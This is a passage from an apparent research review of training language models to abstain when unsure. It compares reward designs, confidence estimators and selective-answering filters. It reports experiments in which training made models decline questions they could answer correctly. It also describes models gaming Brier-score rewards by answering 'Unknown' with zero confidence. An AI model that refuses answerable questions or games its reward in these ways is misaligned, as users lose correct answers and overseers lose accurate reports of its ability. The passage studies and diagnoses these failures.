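The KL penalty is also too weak to rule out complete abstention. If a model that originally attempts an answer 88% of the time stops answering entirely, its KL divergence from the original model is only about 2.1. Typical values of β run from 0.001 to 0.05, so the penalty is at most about 0.1 points. A KL penalty computed in the other direction would grow without limit as the model stopped answering, but standard training doesn't use that version.

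Developers may not notice the problem from the usual training graph, because it appears to show steady improvement. As the model stops answering, it also stops losing points, so its average reward rises toward zero, with the remaining gap shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/t after t steps.

GRPO's normalization causes another problem. Once the model attempts an answer in fewer than about one reply per group, most groups of eight with differing rewards contain seven abstentions and one answer. That answer gets an advantage of +√7 if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, whatever the stated penalty. Training then treats every penalty as 1, which moves the answering threshold to 50%. With a penalty of 4.5, the threshold should be 82%, but training would encourage the model to answer questions it gets right only 50% to 82% of the time. When attempts are more common, the stated penalty affects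 the advantages and discourages answering these questions, so the answer rate on them settles at a level that depends on the group size. Discarding groups in which every reply earns the same reward, a common way to speed up training, doesn't help because it leaves the total training signal per generated reply unchanged.

### A model that declines what it knows

To test the theory, Che and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of trivia questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. The first token of each reply had to be either an answer marker or a refusal, so they could directly read the model's probability of answering instead of estimating it from samples. They didn't use GRPO's normalization, so it can't have caused the result.

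They then checked 500 questions that the model was good at and had not seen in training. The model's median chance of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps in all three runs, and was no more than 0.00002 by step 8,000. Yet when the researchers forced the model to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout. Few experiments show over-abstention this clearly, because the forced answers rule out forgetting as the explanation.

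In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the difficult questions but kept everything else the same, including the KL penalty and the random choices. The median chance of answering the 500 questions stayed at 1.000, so losses on questions the model couldn't answer had caused it to stop answering ones it could. In the collapsed model, the reward gradient was exactly zero and the KL penalty's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the control's reward gradient was 108 at the same step.

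The 7-billion-parameter version started out more cautious, answering only about half of the questions it could get right when given the option to abstain. Training still pushed its chance of answering down to around 0.0001 by the tenth step. It stayed there for about 6,000 steps and recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The median chance of answering returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so a sizable minority of questions remained affected. This was a single run, and few developers would train long enough to see such a recovery. The theory allows for recovery but predicts that it can take extremely long.

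The theory also helps explain why TruthRL worked when KARL's version of it collapsed. Che and colleagues note that TruthRL used an error penalty of only 1 and that training questions with retrieved documents may not meet the first condition. The published results fit this. With documents, the original Llama got 48.8% of CRAG questions right and 43.5% wrong, so answering everything would have gained points. On Natural Questions in KARL, it got 38.7% right and 55.3% wrong, so answering everything would have lost points. However, the theory describes average updates and doesn't explain why KARL's collapse was worst with small batches.

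Che and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. They tested only one family of models, on short questions, with mixtures built to meet the first condition. They didn't test ordinary refusals, in which the model has no fixed point where it must choose between answering and declining. Their analysis also leaves out common features of real training, such as limits on the size of each update.

### Training a confidence report

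Their proposed repair is to make the model answer every question during training and report how confident it is. Software then withholds answers below a chosen confidence, so the model never learns abstention as an action. The reward is

α × (1 if right, otherwise 0) + 1 − (Y − c)²

where c is the reported confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The part after α is the Brier score, a standard measure of how well stated probabilities match events. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the best report is the model's true chance of being right.

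With α set to 2, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. In these experiments, a small classifier estimated confidence from the model's internal state, so it remains unclear whether the repair works when the model states its confidence in words.

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) did use stated confidence, and some of their rewards destroyed the model's accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on math problems and on HotpotQA, a set of questions with source documents. A modified version of HotpotQA had two sources removed. The second column below shows when a model would earn more by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence than by answering as well as it can.

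| Reward | Being wrong pays if the chance of being right is below | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 32.3% | 53.1% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Brier score only | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier score | never | 31.2% | 51.1% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | 50% | 31.9% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
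| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 65% | 27.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 64.7% |

These rewards have no separate category for abstention, so a reply such as "Unknown" counts as a wrong answer. The model can still earn a perfect Brier score by giving that reply with zero confidence, and Tan and colleagues saw such replies by the end of training. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would also leave the user without the right answer and would earn the same reward, so near-zero accuracy alone doesn't show how often the model abstains.

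Che and colleagues also warn that the Brier score alone can reward a model for becoming less accurate. An honest report earns 1 − q(1 − q) on average, where q is the chance of being right, so when q is below one half, the model can raise its score by lowering q slightly and reporting the lower value. They conclude that α must be greater than 1 to prevent this at every level of confidence.

Their warning explains only part of the lost accuracy. On the easiest BigMath problems, a model trained only for correctness got 95% right, while the one trained on the Brier score alone got 0.03%. Accuracy on easy questions should have held up, because a small improvement raises the score when q is above one half. Tan and colleagues' analysis explains this result better because it compares trying with giving up entirely. At 95% accuracy, an honest confidence report earns about 0.95 on average, while "Unknown"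 with zero confidence earns 1 every time.

The mixed rewards show a pattern similar to the three conditions for collapse. Doubling the weight on the Brier score made giving up worthwhile only when the chance of a correct answer was below 50%. Yet accuracy on DeepMath fell to zero even for the easy problems, where a correctness-trained model scored 53%, compared with about 40% on the medium and hard problems. The same reward did little harm on BigMath and HotpotQA, where the model did well on most or all groups. Losses on hard questions may therefore have spread to easier ones here too, although the study doesn't isolate the cause as Che and colleagues' control run did.

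Removing abstention as an action is thus not enough if the model can write "Unknown" as its answer. The correctness reward also has to be large enough. Tan and colleagues got good results with equal weights, and Che and colleagues' α of 2 leaves a wider margin.

### Whether the abstention reward controls coverage

In theory, a developer could choose how cautious a model becomes by changing the reward for abstaining, because a reward of *a* sets the answering threshold at (1 + *a*)/2. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) call this reward a direct control knob. They trained two small models on multiple-choice medical exam questions from MedMCQA, with "I don't know" added as an option. The last three columns show the percentage of questions declined.

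| Abstention reward | Threshold in theory | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B | Granite 3.3 2B after R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7 | 6.5 | 8 |
| 0 | 50% | 78 | 16 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 55% | not tested | not tested | 5 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100 | 41 | not tested |

Only Qwen responds gradually as the control setting changes. Granite's rate jumps from 7% to 78% in one step, and after R-Tuning it hardly responds at all. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's jump is far too large to be noise.

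The jump occurs at about the threshold expected from the first of Che and colleagues' conditions. Before training, Granite was right on 48% of the questions it attempted, so answering everything loses points once the threshold passes 48%. Qwen was right on 71%, above every threshold tested. But the condition isn't sufficient for collapse, since Granite after R-Tuning stayed at 5% abstention even with a threshold of 55%.

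A reward for abstaining can't increase abstention if the model never abstains during training. On open-ended math problems, the original Granite replied "I don't know" 0.03% of the time. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, the rate was zero. When R-Tuning had first trained the model to abstain, reinforcement learning produced abstention rates of 5% at a reward of −0.95, 44% at −0.5 and 96% at 0.

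Wei and colleagues found a more orderly pattern with Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the model declined 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of the questions. Right answers fell from 57.7% to 56.6% to 50.5%, while wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) change the error penalty instead, which has the same effect on the threshold. They report a frontier of trade-offs on competition math and medical questions, and the medical result carried over to a dataset not used in training. They also propose passing a question through a series of models with different tolerances for risk. This is useful only if the penalty affects when a model abstains. Their results favor the view that the reward gives some control over abstention.

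The strongest evidence against that view comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5 7B with five abstention rewards on three sets of factual questions. At −1, where an abstention earns the same as an error, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9, the share of questions it answered dropped abruptly, although in theory it should abstain only when its chance of being correct is below 5%. Raising the reward further, to −0.75, −0.5 and 0, changed that share little and sometimes increased it, when a higher reward for abstaining should reduce it.

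They found similar results in larger tests with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points across the three rewards. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, coverage rose from 38.2% to 45.5% as the abstention reward increased.

GRPO's normalization probably explains the jump. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, the advantages are the same for any abstention reward above −1. With five errors and three abstentions, for example, the advantage of abstaining is +1.29 whether the reward is −0.9 or 0. The exact reward matters only in groups that also contain a right answer. Such groups are common in multiple-choice tests, where eight random guesses among four options include a right one 90% of the time, but rarer on obscure factual questions. This difference could be why Jha and colleagues' Qwen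 model responded gradually and Zhang, Wang and colleagues' did not.

The narrow band was not harmless, because the models answered many questions that the reward should have taught them to decline. At a reward of 0.5, all three models got 29% to 39% of their answers wrong on both Natural Questions and PopQA, whereas a model that followed a 75% threshold would get no more than 25% wrong. A narrow band could be harmless if a model were nearly always right on some questions and nearly always wrong on the rest, since thresholds of 25% and 75% would then select the same questions.

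## Trained-in abstention compared with adjustable thresholds

Most of the methods described so far train a model to decide, as it writes its reply, whether to answer. The alternative is selective answering, in which the model answers every question and a confidence estimator scores each answer. Separate software then replaces answers that score below the deployment threshold with "I don't know".

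Both designs lose right answers, but only selective answering makes the loss easy to undo. Lowering the threshold releases answers the software has withheld, whereas a model trained to abstain produces no answer, and getting one takes a new prompt or more training. A quiz app and a clinic could therefore run the same model with different thresholds. However, selective answering also needs an estimator, and the quality of its decisions depends on how accurate the estimator's scores are.

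### Four ways to estimate confidence

Token probability is the estimate that takes the least computation, because the software only averages the log-probabilities that the model already computed for the tokens of its answer. The average can mislead, because many tokens carry no factual content and because the model splits a correct answer's probability among its wordings when several are natural.

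Self-evaluation adds one short step. In P(True), the software gives the model the question and its proposed answer, prompts it to judge whether the answer is true, and compares the probabilities it assigns to "True" and "False". In a simpler version, the software prompts the model to state its confidence as a number.

Agreement among samples costs more. The model answers the same question several times, and the software checks how often the answers match. Semantic entropy, a common version, groups the answers by meaning and computes

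H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, and ten different ones give 2.30. The model that named Stockholm eight times, London once and Antwerp once would score 0.64. The method needs several extra answers per question, and someone or something has to compare them. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, used a language model to compare every pair, so the number of comparisons grew with the square of the number of samples. Comparing only the main answer with the others is cheaper. No version can catch a mistake that the model repeats every time.

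A probe is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. Fitting one requires answers labeled right or wrong and access to the activations. Companies that sell a model as an online service rarely give that access. Once fitted, a probe adds almost no computation.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, compared several estimators by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would give 50%. The table gives averages for Qwen2.5 7B over five sets of factual questions.

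| Estimator | Extra work per question | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | Almost none | 64.8% |
| Stated confidence | A few more tokens | 67.2% |
| Agreement in meaning among samples | 20 more answers, plus comparisons | 73.6% |
| Trained estimator (EliCal) | One pass over the question | 84.4% |

The scores behind these averages vary widely between question sets. Agreement among samples scored 90.2% on TriviaQA but 55.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining facts. A developer therefore can't assume an estimator that works on trivia will work elsewhere.

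Ni and colleagues' method, EliCal, adds LoRA weights that predict, before the model answers, how likely it is to be right. It first trains these weights to predict how often the model's sampled answers agree, using about 560,000 questions without reference answers, and then trains them on 1,000 questions with correctness labels. The result is about 98% as good as using labels for all 560,000, while training on the 1,000 labels alone scored 73.4%.

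The number of labels is small, but sampling 20 answers per question means generating more than 11 million answers. Two samples per question gave an equally good estimator, which cuts the total to about 1.1 million.

Estimating confidence before the model answers saves the most computation, but the question alone may not show where the reasoning will go wrong. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen et al., 2026) instead uses a probe that reads the model's activations as it works through a math problem and stops the model when the predicted chance of success falls below a cutoff. On the hard problems in OlympiadBench, Microsoft's small model Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered everything. With the cutoff set to stop 90% of attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for simpler methods. At that setting, the probe saved nearly as many tokens as deciding from the question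 alone. When it stopped only 10% of attempts, it kept 63% to 86% of those savings.

### Splitting risk into two abilities

In their first experiments, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that TruthRL had lower average risk than selective answering with the original model at matched coverage. To find out whether this came from better answers or from better decisions about when to abstain, they counted what happened to the original model's errors:

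errors after = errors before − (errors corrected − right answers broken) − errors withheld

In the 1,000-question example used earlier, the base model made 400 errors. Training corrected 30 of them, broke 10 right answers and withheld 240 errors, which leaves 400 − (30 − 10) − 240 = 140. Dividing every term by the number of questions answered gives the risk:

r = r₀/c − G_ans − [(1 − c)/c] × G_dis

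Here r₀ is the base model's risk when it answers everything, and c is the trained model's coverage. G_ans is answering ability, the net number of errors corrected as a share of the questions answered. G_dis is distinguishing ability, the share of abstentions that replaced a wrong answer. In the example:

- G_ans = (30 − 10)/620 = 3.2%
- G_dis = 240/380 = 63.2%
- r = 0.645 − 0.032 − 0.613 × 0.632 = 0.226, the 22.6% risk found earlier

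Distinguishing ability also measures over-abstention, because the other 36.8% of abstentions replaced right answers. Withholding answers at random would score about 40%, the base model's error rate. The confidence cutoff in the earlier example left 130 errors among 620 answers, so it withheld 270 errors and 110 right answers, for a distinguishing ability of 71.1%. Its answering ability is zero because a cutoff doesn't change any answers, but its risk is still lower than the trained model's.

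The effect of distinguishing ability on risk is proportional to (1 − c)/c, where c is coverage. One more percentage point of distinguishing ability lowers risk by 0.25 percentage points at 80% coverage and by four at 20% coverage.

### How abstention training compares with a filter

Zhang, Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which reasons at length before answering. They asked questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects, and gave the models no documents to consult. They trained a separate model for each of the nine combinations of model and question set.

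Across the nine, semantic entropy applied to the original model had an average distinguishing ability of 84.6%, and TruthRL had 84.3%. In either design, roughly one abstention in six replaced an answer that the original model would have got right. Weaker estimators lost far more correct answers, with P(True) scoring 74.8% and token probability 59.5%.

TruthRL's advantage came from its answers. It corrected more errors than it introduced in all nine combinations, for an average answering ability of 5.1%. An earlier study of classifiers similarly found that a system trained to reject inputs improved because of better classification rather than better rejection.

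If the gain comes from better answers, ordinary accuracy training should produce it too. To test this, the team trained each original model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then added a confidence estimator. They call this method TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". The abstention-trained methods they compared it with started from the same models and used the same training questions. Each row of the table gives average risk at the coverage of the method named on the left, and TruthRL's row averages three abstention rewards.

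| Abstention-trained method | Its own risk | Original model, semantic entropy | Original model, probe | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 27.4% | 31.2% | 31.4% | 27.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

The results for R-Tuning and UCPO are the strongest evidence against abstention training. Semantic entropy on the original model, with no training, had lower average risk than either method. With a probe, TAPS beat R-Tuning by 8.1 percentage points and UCPO by 9.4.

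TAPS with a probe beat TruthRL by only 1.5 points on average, and that lead came entirely from one model. On Qwen3 8B, TAPS won all nine comparisons, by an average of 5.05 points. On the other two models, TruthRL won 10 of 18 comparisons, including those at all three rewards with Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, and its average risk was 0.3 points lower. With semantic entropy instead of a probe, TAPS and TruthRL were practically tied overall. For models that don't reason at length, then, the two methods have about the same risk, and the reason to choose TAPS is its adjustable threshold.

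Accuracy training raised accuracy in all nine combinations, by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but it often made Llama's own confidence signals less informative. The probe was less affected because the team refitted it to each trained model. A developer who improves a model's accuracy but keeps its old confidence estimator could lose part of the benefit.

The comparison covers small models and short factual questions, and each model's training and test questions came from the same collection. It doesn't show which design works better on new kinds of questions, on documents or on long tasks. The team also set each cutoff by ranking the test answers, to match coverage exactly. In ordinary use, a developer has to choose the cutoff before seeing the questions.

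### A cutoff chosen in advance

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tested thresholds chosen in advance on Qwen3 14B. The baseline was a P(True) filter, with scores converted into probabilities of being right using 500 TriviaQA questions. It released an answer only if that probability exceeded the requested threshold.

At a threshold of 0.65, the filter answered 40.2% of new TriviaQA questions and got 23.0% of those wrong, which is within the 35% error rate that the threshold allows. At 0.85, it answered only two of 2,000 questions, both correctly, which is too few to be of much use. A threshold can always be changed, but few settings may be useful if the estimator is weak.

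A better selector fixed much of this. The researchers trained a separate set of added weights to judge answers, using 8,000 of the model's own answers labeled for correctness. With this selector, the system answered about 41% of the questions at a threshold of 0.65, and 16.2% of its answers were wrong. At 0.85, it answered 21%, and 11.3% of its answers were wrong. Averaged over both thresholds, coverage rose from 20.2% to 30.9% while risk fell from 23.0% to 14.5%, a combination that few of the training methods achieve.

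The selector failed on Natural Questions, though. The researchers kept the TriviaQA settings, and 45.7% of the answers released at 0.65 were wrong, as were 33.8% of those released at 0.85. Under the study's scoring rule, a system that declined every question would have scored higher. The grading wrongly rejected some correct answers because their wording differed from the reference. Correcting a sample of the grades brought the selector's score close to zero but not above it.

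### Asking for a threshold in the prompt

A trained model would be as adjustable as a filter if its prompt could set the threshold. In 2024 Cheng and colleagues trained a model that roughly does this. They labeled their training questions ten times, with label thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, and added a set in which every target was "I don't know". Each question began by stating the model's "knowledge expression confidence level", from 0 for the all-refusal set to 1.0 for the most lenient labels. After supervised fine-tuning on all the sets together, the model performed about as well at each level as a model trained for that level alone. At the strictest level above 0, it answered 27.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly, and the separate model answered 28.6% correctly.

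Reinforcement learning has not reproduced this control. The Qwen3 14B study also trained the model itself to decide when to abstain. The prompt gave a threshold of 0.60, 0.75 or 0.90, and the training penalty was set to match it. Raising the requested threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 then lowered coverage on TriviaQA by only 2 percentage points, compared with about 20 for the selector. In a control version where the prompt varied but the penalty stayed fixed, coverage fell by 2.2 points. The small response therefore came from the wording of the prompt, and there was no sign that matching the penalty added anything.

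The reward used in that study partly explains why. A right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one −t, and an abstention 0, where t is the threshold. If all eight replies in a group are answers, raising t lowers every reward by the same amount, and comparing the replies with each other cancels the change. The model can learn what the threshold means only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

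Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported a similar failure with a different reward in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3 4B on math problems with a random threshold t in each prompt and an error penalty of t/(1 − t). The model's refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold, and it declined too often even at t = 0, where errors carried no penalty.

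Models without such training respond just as weakly. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, that a wrong answer would lose them between 0.1 and 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Yet the models still answered almost everything, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions that they mostly got wrong. Telling them to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

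The researchers then ignored the models' own decisions and used software to apply Chow's rule to the models' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised every model's score. GPT-5 nano's score, for example, rose from −0.688 to −0.004 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the models had not acted on. But all ten scores remained below zero, so declining every question would still have been better. Most of the models were badly overconfident, which a correct rule can't make up for. All ten models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond better.

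Prompts strongly affect whether a model abstains. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They advise developers to put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before a user's message.

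This result concerns questions that have no answer, such as math problems with missing information, so it may not apply to facts that a model doesn't know. Still, it fits Moon's finding that one added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Adding a line to the prompt can turn abstention on or off, but models rarely adjust how much they abstain to match a number given there. Cheng and colleagues' experiment may have turned out differently because the model was given explicit targets for every level, often with different targets for the same question.

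### Moving the threshold out of the prompt

After their first attempt failed, Wu and colleagues had the model answer every question and state a confidence p, leaving software to withhold the answer if p is below t. To get a reward that suits every threshold, they averaged over all of them. For a given t, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. The software shows the answer for thresholds up to p and abstains for the rest. With Y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

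∫₀ᵖ (2Y − 1) dt + ∫ₚ¹ (2t − 1) dt = 2pY − p² = Y − (Y − p)²

This is a correctness reward plus a Brier score with equal weight, the combination that preserved accuracy in Tan and colleagues' experiments.

They measured how much thresholding improved the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds and put on a log scale. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard math problems, their small model gained 0.806 and GPT-5 gained 0.207. Each gain is relative to the model's own ratio when it answers everything, so the small model may still get far fewer problems right. The small model was also about as well calibrated as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA, despite training only on math. Che and colleagues reached the same design from their analysis of collapse.

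### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal abstention chooses the threshold so that the rate of wrong answers stays below a limit on average. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues start with n calibration questions that have known answers. They pick the lowest threshold that satisfies

(W + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where W is the number of wrong answers released on the calibration questions and α is the limit. With 1,000 questions and a limit of 10%, the threshold may let through at most 99 wrong answers. The model needs no further training, and the method works with any confidence score. With Google's Gemini Pro, it kept errors within the limit on the question sets tested. Scores based on agreement among samples led to fewer abstentions than token probability on long answers and about the same number on short ones.

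The guarantee limits the hallucination rate but not the risk. A system that answers only 20% of questions could get half of its answers wrong and still meet a 10% limit. The limit also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so one unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. Stricter versions hold with high probability for a single calibration set, but they need a wider safety margin and so withhold more answers.

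The proof also assumes that the calibration questions and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. This holds if both are drawn at random from the same source, but not when users move on to new topics. The selector's failure on Natural Questions illustrates the problem, although that study didn't use a conformal method. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar way of tuning thresholds on held-out questions and claims no guarantee, partly for this reason.

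The method also does not limit over-abstention. If the estimator is poor, staying within the error limit may require withholding most answers, including many correct ones.

### When to train abstention into the model

Selective answering requires software around the model, which some uses don't allow. People who download a model may run it with no filter, and then the model can decline a question only if it learned to during training. An app that displays text as the model writes it can't withhold an answer it has already shown, though it could use an estimator like EliCal that scores the question first. Sampling ten answers to every question may take too much compute, and a probe requires access to the model's activations.

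Training is also reasonable when one level of caution suits every user and the trained model happens to reach it. TruthRL's risk was about as low as that of TAPS on two of the three models, and it needs no estimator after training. R-Tuning and UCPO are harder to justify where a filter is possible, because filtering the original model gave better results. A developer considering training can easily check whether filtering would work better by running a strong estimator on the original model at the same coverage.

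Combining the two designs gives only partial control. Zhang, Wang and colleagues fitted a probe to TruthRL's answers with Qwen3 8B and used it to withhold more of them, but the probe couldn't recover answers that the model had never written. On Natural Questions and PopQA, the combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage but did worse near TruthRL's own coverage. On TriviaQA, the two were about equal.

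## Effects on attempted answers and general capabilities

If a model's answers are more accurate after honesty fine-tuning, it may have learned to answer better, or it may only have stopped attempting hard questions. Take a model that gets 90% of 500 easy questions right and 30% of 500 hard ones, and compare two ways that training could change it:

| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined | Attempted-answer accuracy |
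|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 600 | 400 | 0 | 60% |
| Declines every hard question | 450 | 50 | 500 | 90% |
| Answers everything, but better | 700 | 300 | 0 | 70% |

The version that declines the hard questions has by far the highest accuracy on the questions it attempts, although none of its answers improved and users get 150 fewer correct answers.

Two checks can expose this effect. One is to count right answers as a share of all questions. Abstaining can't raise that share, so if it goes up, some answers must have improved. The other is to score the original model on only the questions that the trained model attempts. In the example, the original would also get 90% of those right. Zhang and colleagues ran this second check on R-Tuning in 2023 and found that the original model also did well on those questions. They reasonably conclude that R-Tuning selects questions within the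 model's knowledge, but the result also means that much of the gain in accuracy came from that selection.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) shows this effect in models that search for information before answering. Without refusals in the fine-tuning data, the model got 53.0% of all questions right. With 10% refusals, it declined 10.9% of questions and got 52.5% right, but its attempted-answer accuracy rose to 59.3%. With 20% refusals, it declined another 2.2% of questions, and the share it got right fell another 1.3 points. It chose the additional questions to decline about as well as random selection would have, yet attempted-answer accuracy still rose slightly, to 59.5%.

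In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason, judge whether their draft answer was reliable, and then answer or abstain. The reward favored abstention only when all 16 attempts at a question failed. The table averages their results for Qwen2.5 7B over two math tests and two commonsense and science tests.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined | Attempted-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
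| Standard chat model | 70.8% | 29.2% | 0% | 70.8% |
| Prompt that allows abstention | 63.6% | 20.3% | 16.1% | 75.9% |
| R-Tuning | 62.2% | 24.3% | 13.6% | 71.9% |
| TruthRL | 67.4% | 23.3% | 9.3% | 74.3% |
| Reflection without abstention | 72.2% | 27.8% | 0% | 72.2% |
| REIN | 71.5% | 18.9% | 9.6% | 79.1% |

REIN's seven-point lead over reflection alone comes from declining questions, since it gave 0.7 points fewer right answers. But it declined well-chosen questions, as it also gave 8.9 points fewer wrong answers. R-Tuning gave 8.6 points fewer right answers than the chat model and only 4.9 points fewer wrong ones. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, its accuracy on attempted answers was 64.3%, compared with 69.5% for the chat model. Declining questions should raise that figure, so either R-Tuning's answers got worse or it declined the wrong questions.

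### Keeping the answer and adding a flag

The two effects are easy to separate in a model that always answers and only flags uncertain answers. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B this way. The researchers sampled five answers to each training question and gave more weight to questions the model got right more often. If all five answers were wrong, they kept the reference answer as the target and added a special "I don't know" token after it. They also trained an R-Tuning version with the same token. Users can hide flagged answers or ignore the flag.

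| Test | Right, ordinary fine-tuning | Right, R-Tuning | Right, weighted method | Right answers flagged, R-Tuning | Right answers flagged, weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general) | 31.0% | 30.3% | 29.8% | 50.2% | 11.4% |
| MedQA (medical) | 20.4% | 19.7% | 18.5% | 75.3% | 21.6% |
| SciQ (science) | 62.7% | 64.6% | 62.6% | 44.4% | 3.7% |

R-Tuning left the model's ability almost unchanged, but software that hid every flagged answer would show users correct answers to only about 15% of HaluEval questions, half as many as the model produced. Measured by ordinary accuracy, that would look like a severe loss of knowledge. The weighted method's losses of 0.1 to 1.9 points are small, and the HaluEval difference could be chance, since that test has only 2,000 questions.

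### Helpfulness and general knowledge

Yang and colleagues tested whether honesty fine-tuning makes a model worse at work unrelated to trivia. They gave their Llama 2 Chat 13B models 1,320 requests covering 55 kinds of task, including summarizing, coding, writing emails and giving advice. Two language models, GPT-4 and the much smaller Auto-J, rated the replies from 1 to 10.

| Version | All tasks, GPT-4 | All tasks, Auto-J | Code, GPT-4 | Code, Auto-J |
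|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.62 | 5.56 | 6.11 | 4.59 |
| Confidence, in words | 8.61 | 5.54 | 5.70 | 4.52 |
| Multisample | 8.56 | 5.52 | 5.69 | 4.61 |

The overall score fell by at most 0.06 points. GPT-4's ratings for code fell by about 0.4 points for both trained versions, their largest change in any category, but Auto-J's ratings showed no consistent drop. Only 120 of the requests involved code, so determining whether the loss is real would require tests that run the programs.

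The test may also understate how much helpfulness the model loses in ordinary use. Every training prompt included a line allowing the model to say it couldn't answer, but the researchers left that line out of the helpfulness test. A single line like this can change how often a model abstains, so the model might abstain unnecessarily more often in a chat app that keeps it in the system prompt.

On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, the trained models at first lost nothing. The results changed when Yang and colleagues added 284 MMLU questions to the 8,000 trivia questions used for training:

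| Version | Right, trivia training only | Right, MMLU questions added | Original's right answers declined, MMLU questions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.3% | 43.4% | 0% |
| Confidence, in words | 49.9% | 48.8% | 5.3% |
| Multisample | 49.9% | 33.7% | 44.6% |

The original model answered 47.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Models trained only on trivia rarely abstained on these questions, so their good scores partly reflect that they hadn't learned to abstain in the new format. After added examples taught the Multisample model to do so, it declined almost half of the questions that the original had answered correctly, or 21% of the test, which is more than enough to explain its lower score. The model given ordinary fine-tuning lost six points without abstaining at all, which Yang and colleagues attribute to training on answers the model didn't know.

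### Instruction following and code

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) trained models to answer when a supplied text contained enough information and to abstain when it didn't. On IFEval, the trained models generally followed instructions at least as well as their base models. The mix of training examples affected abstention more than instruction following. Models trained only on examples with answers severely over-answered, and those trained only on abstentions severely over-abstained.

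Becker and colleagues' model declined some IFEval prompts, probably because its training data contained mistaken refusals rather than because of abstention training in general.

*Honesty Is a Race* gives a clearer example of training on one kind of item harming performance on another. Two small code models had to judge whether programs were correct. The verdict "buggy" earned a reward r if the model gave an input that made the program fail, while "correct" earned a reward b without any check. If p is the model's initial success rate at finding such inputs, the average reward for answering "buggy" on a buggy program is pr/b times the reward for answering "correct".

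With that ratio at 2, both models recognized correct programs about as well as before training. At 3, they judged only 45% and 52% of correct programs to be correct. Training never rewarded calling a correct program buggy, because no input can make a correct program fail, so the habit must have spread from the buggy programs. "Buggy" is a checkable verdict rather than an abstention, but abstaining could spread in the same way if it is rewarded generously. Testing only on buggy programs would have shown an increase in reported bugs but not the drop in accuracy on correct programs.

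### Full fine-tuning and adapters

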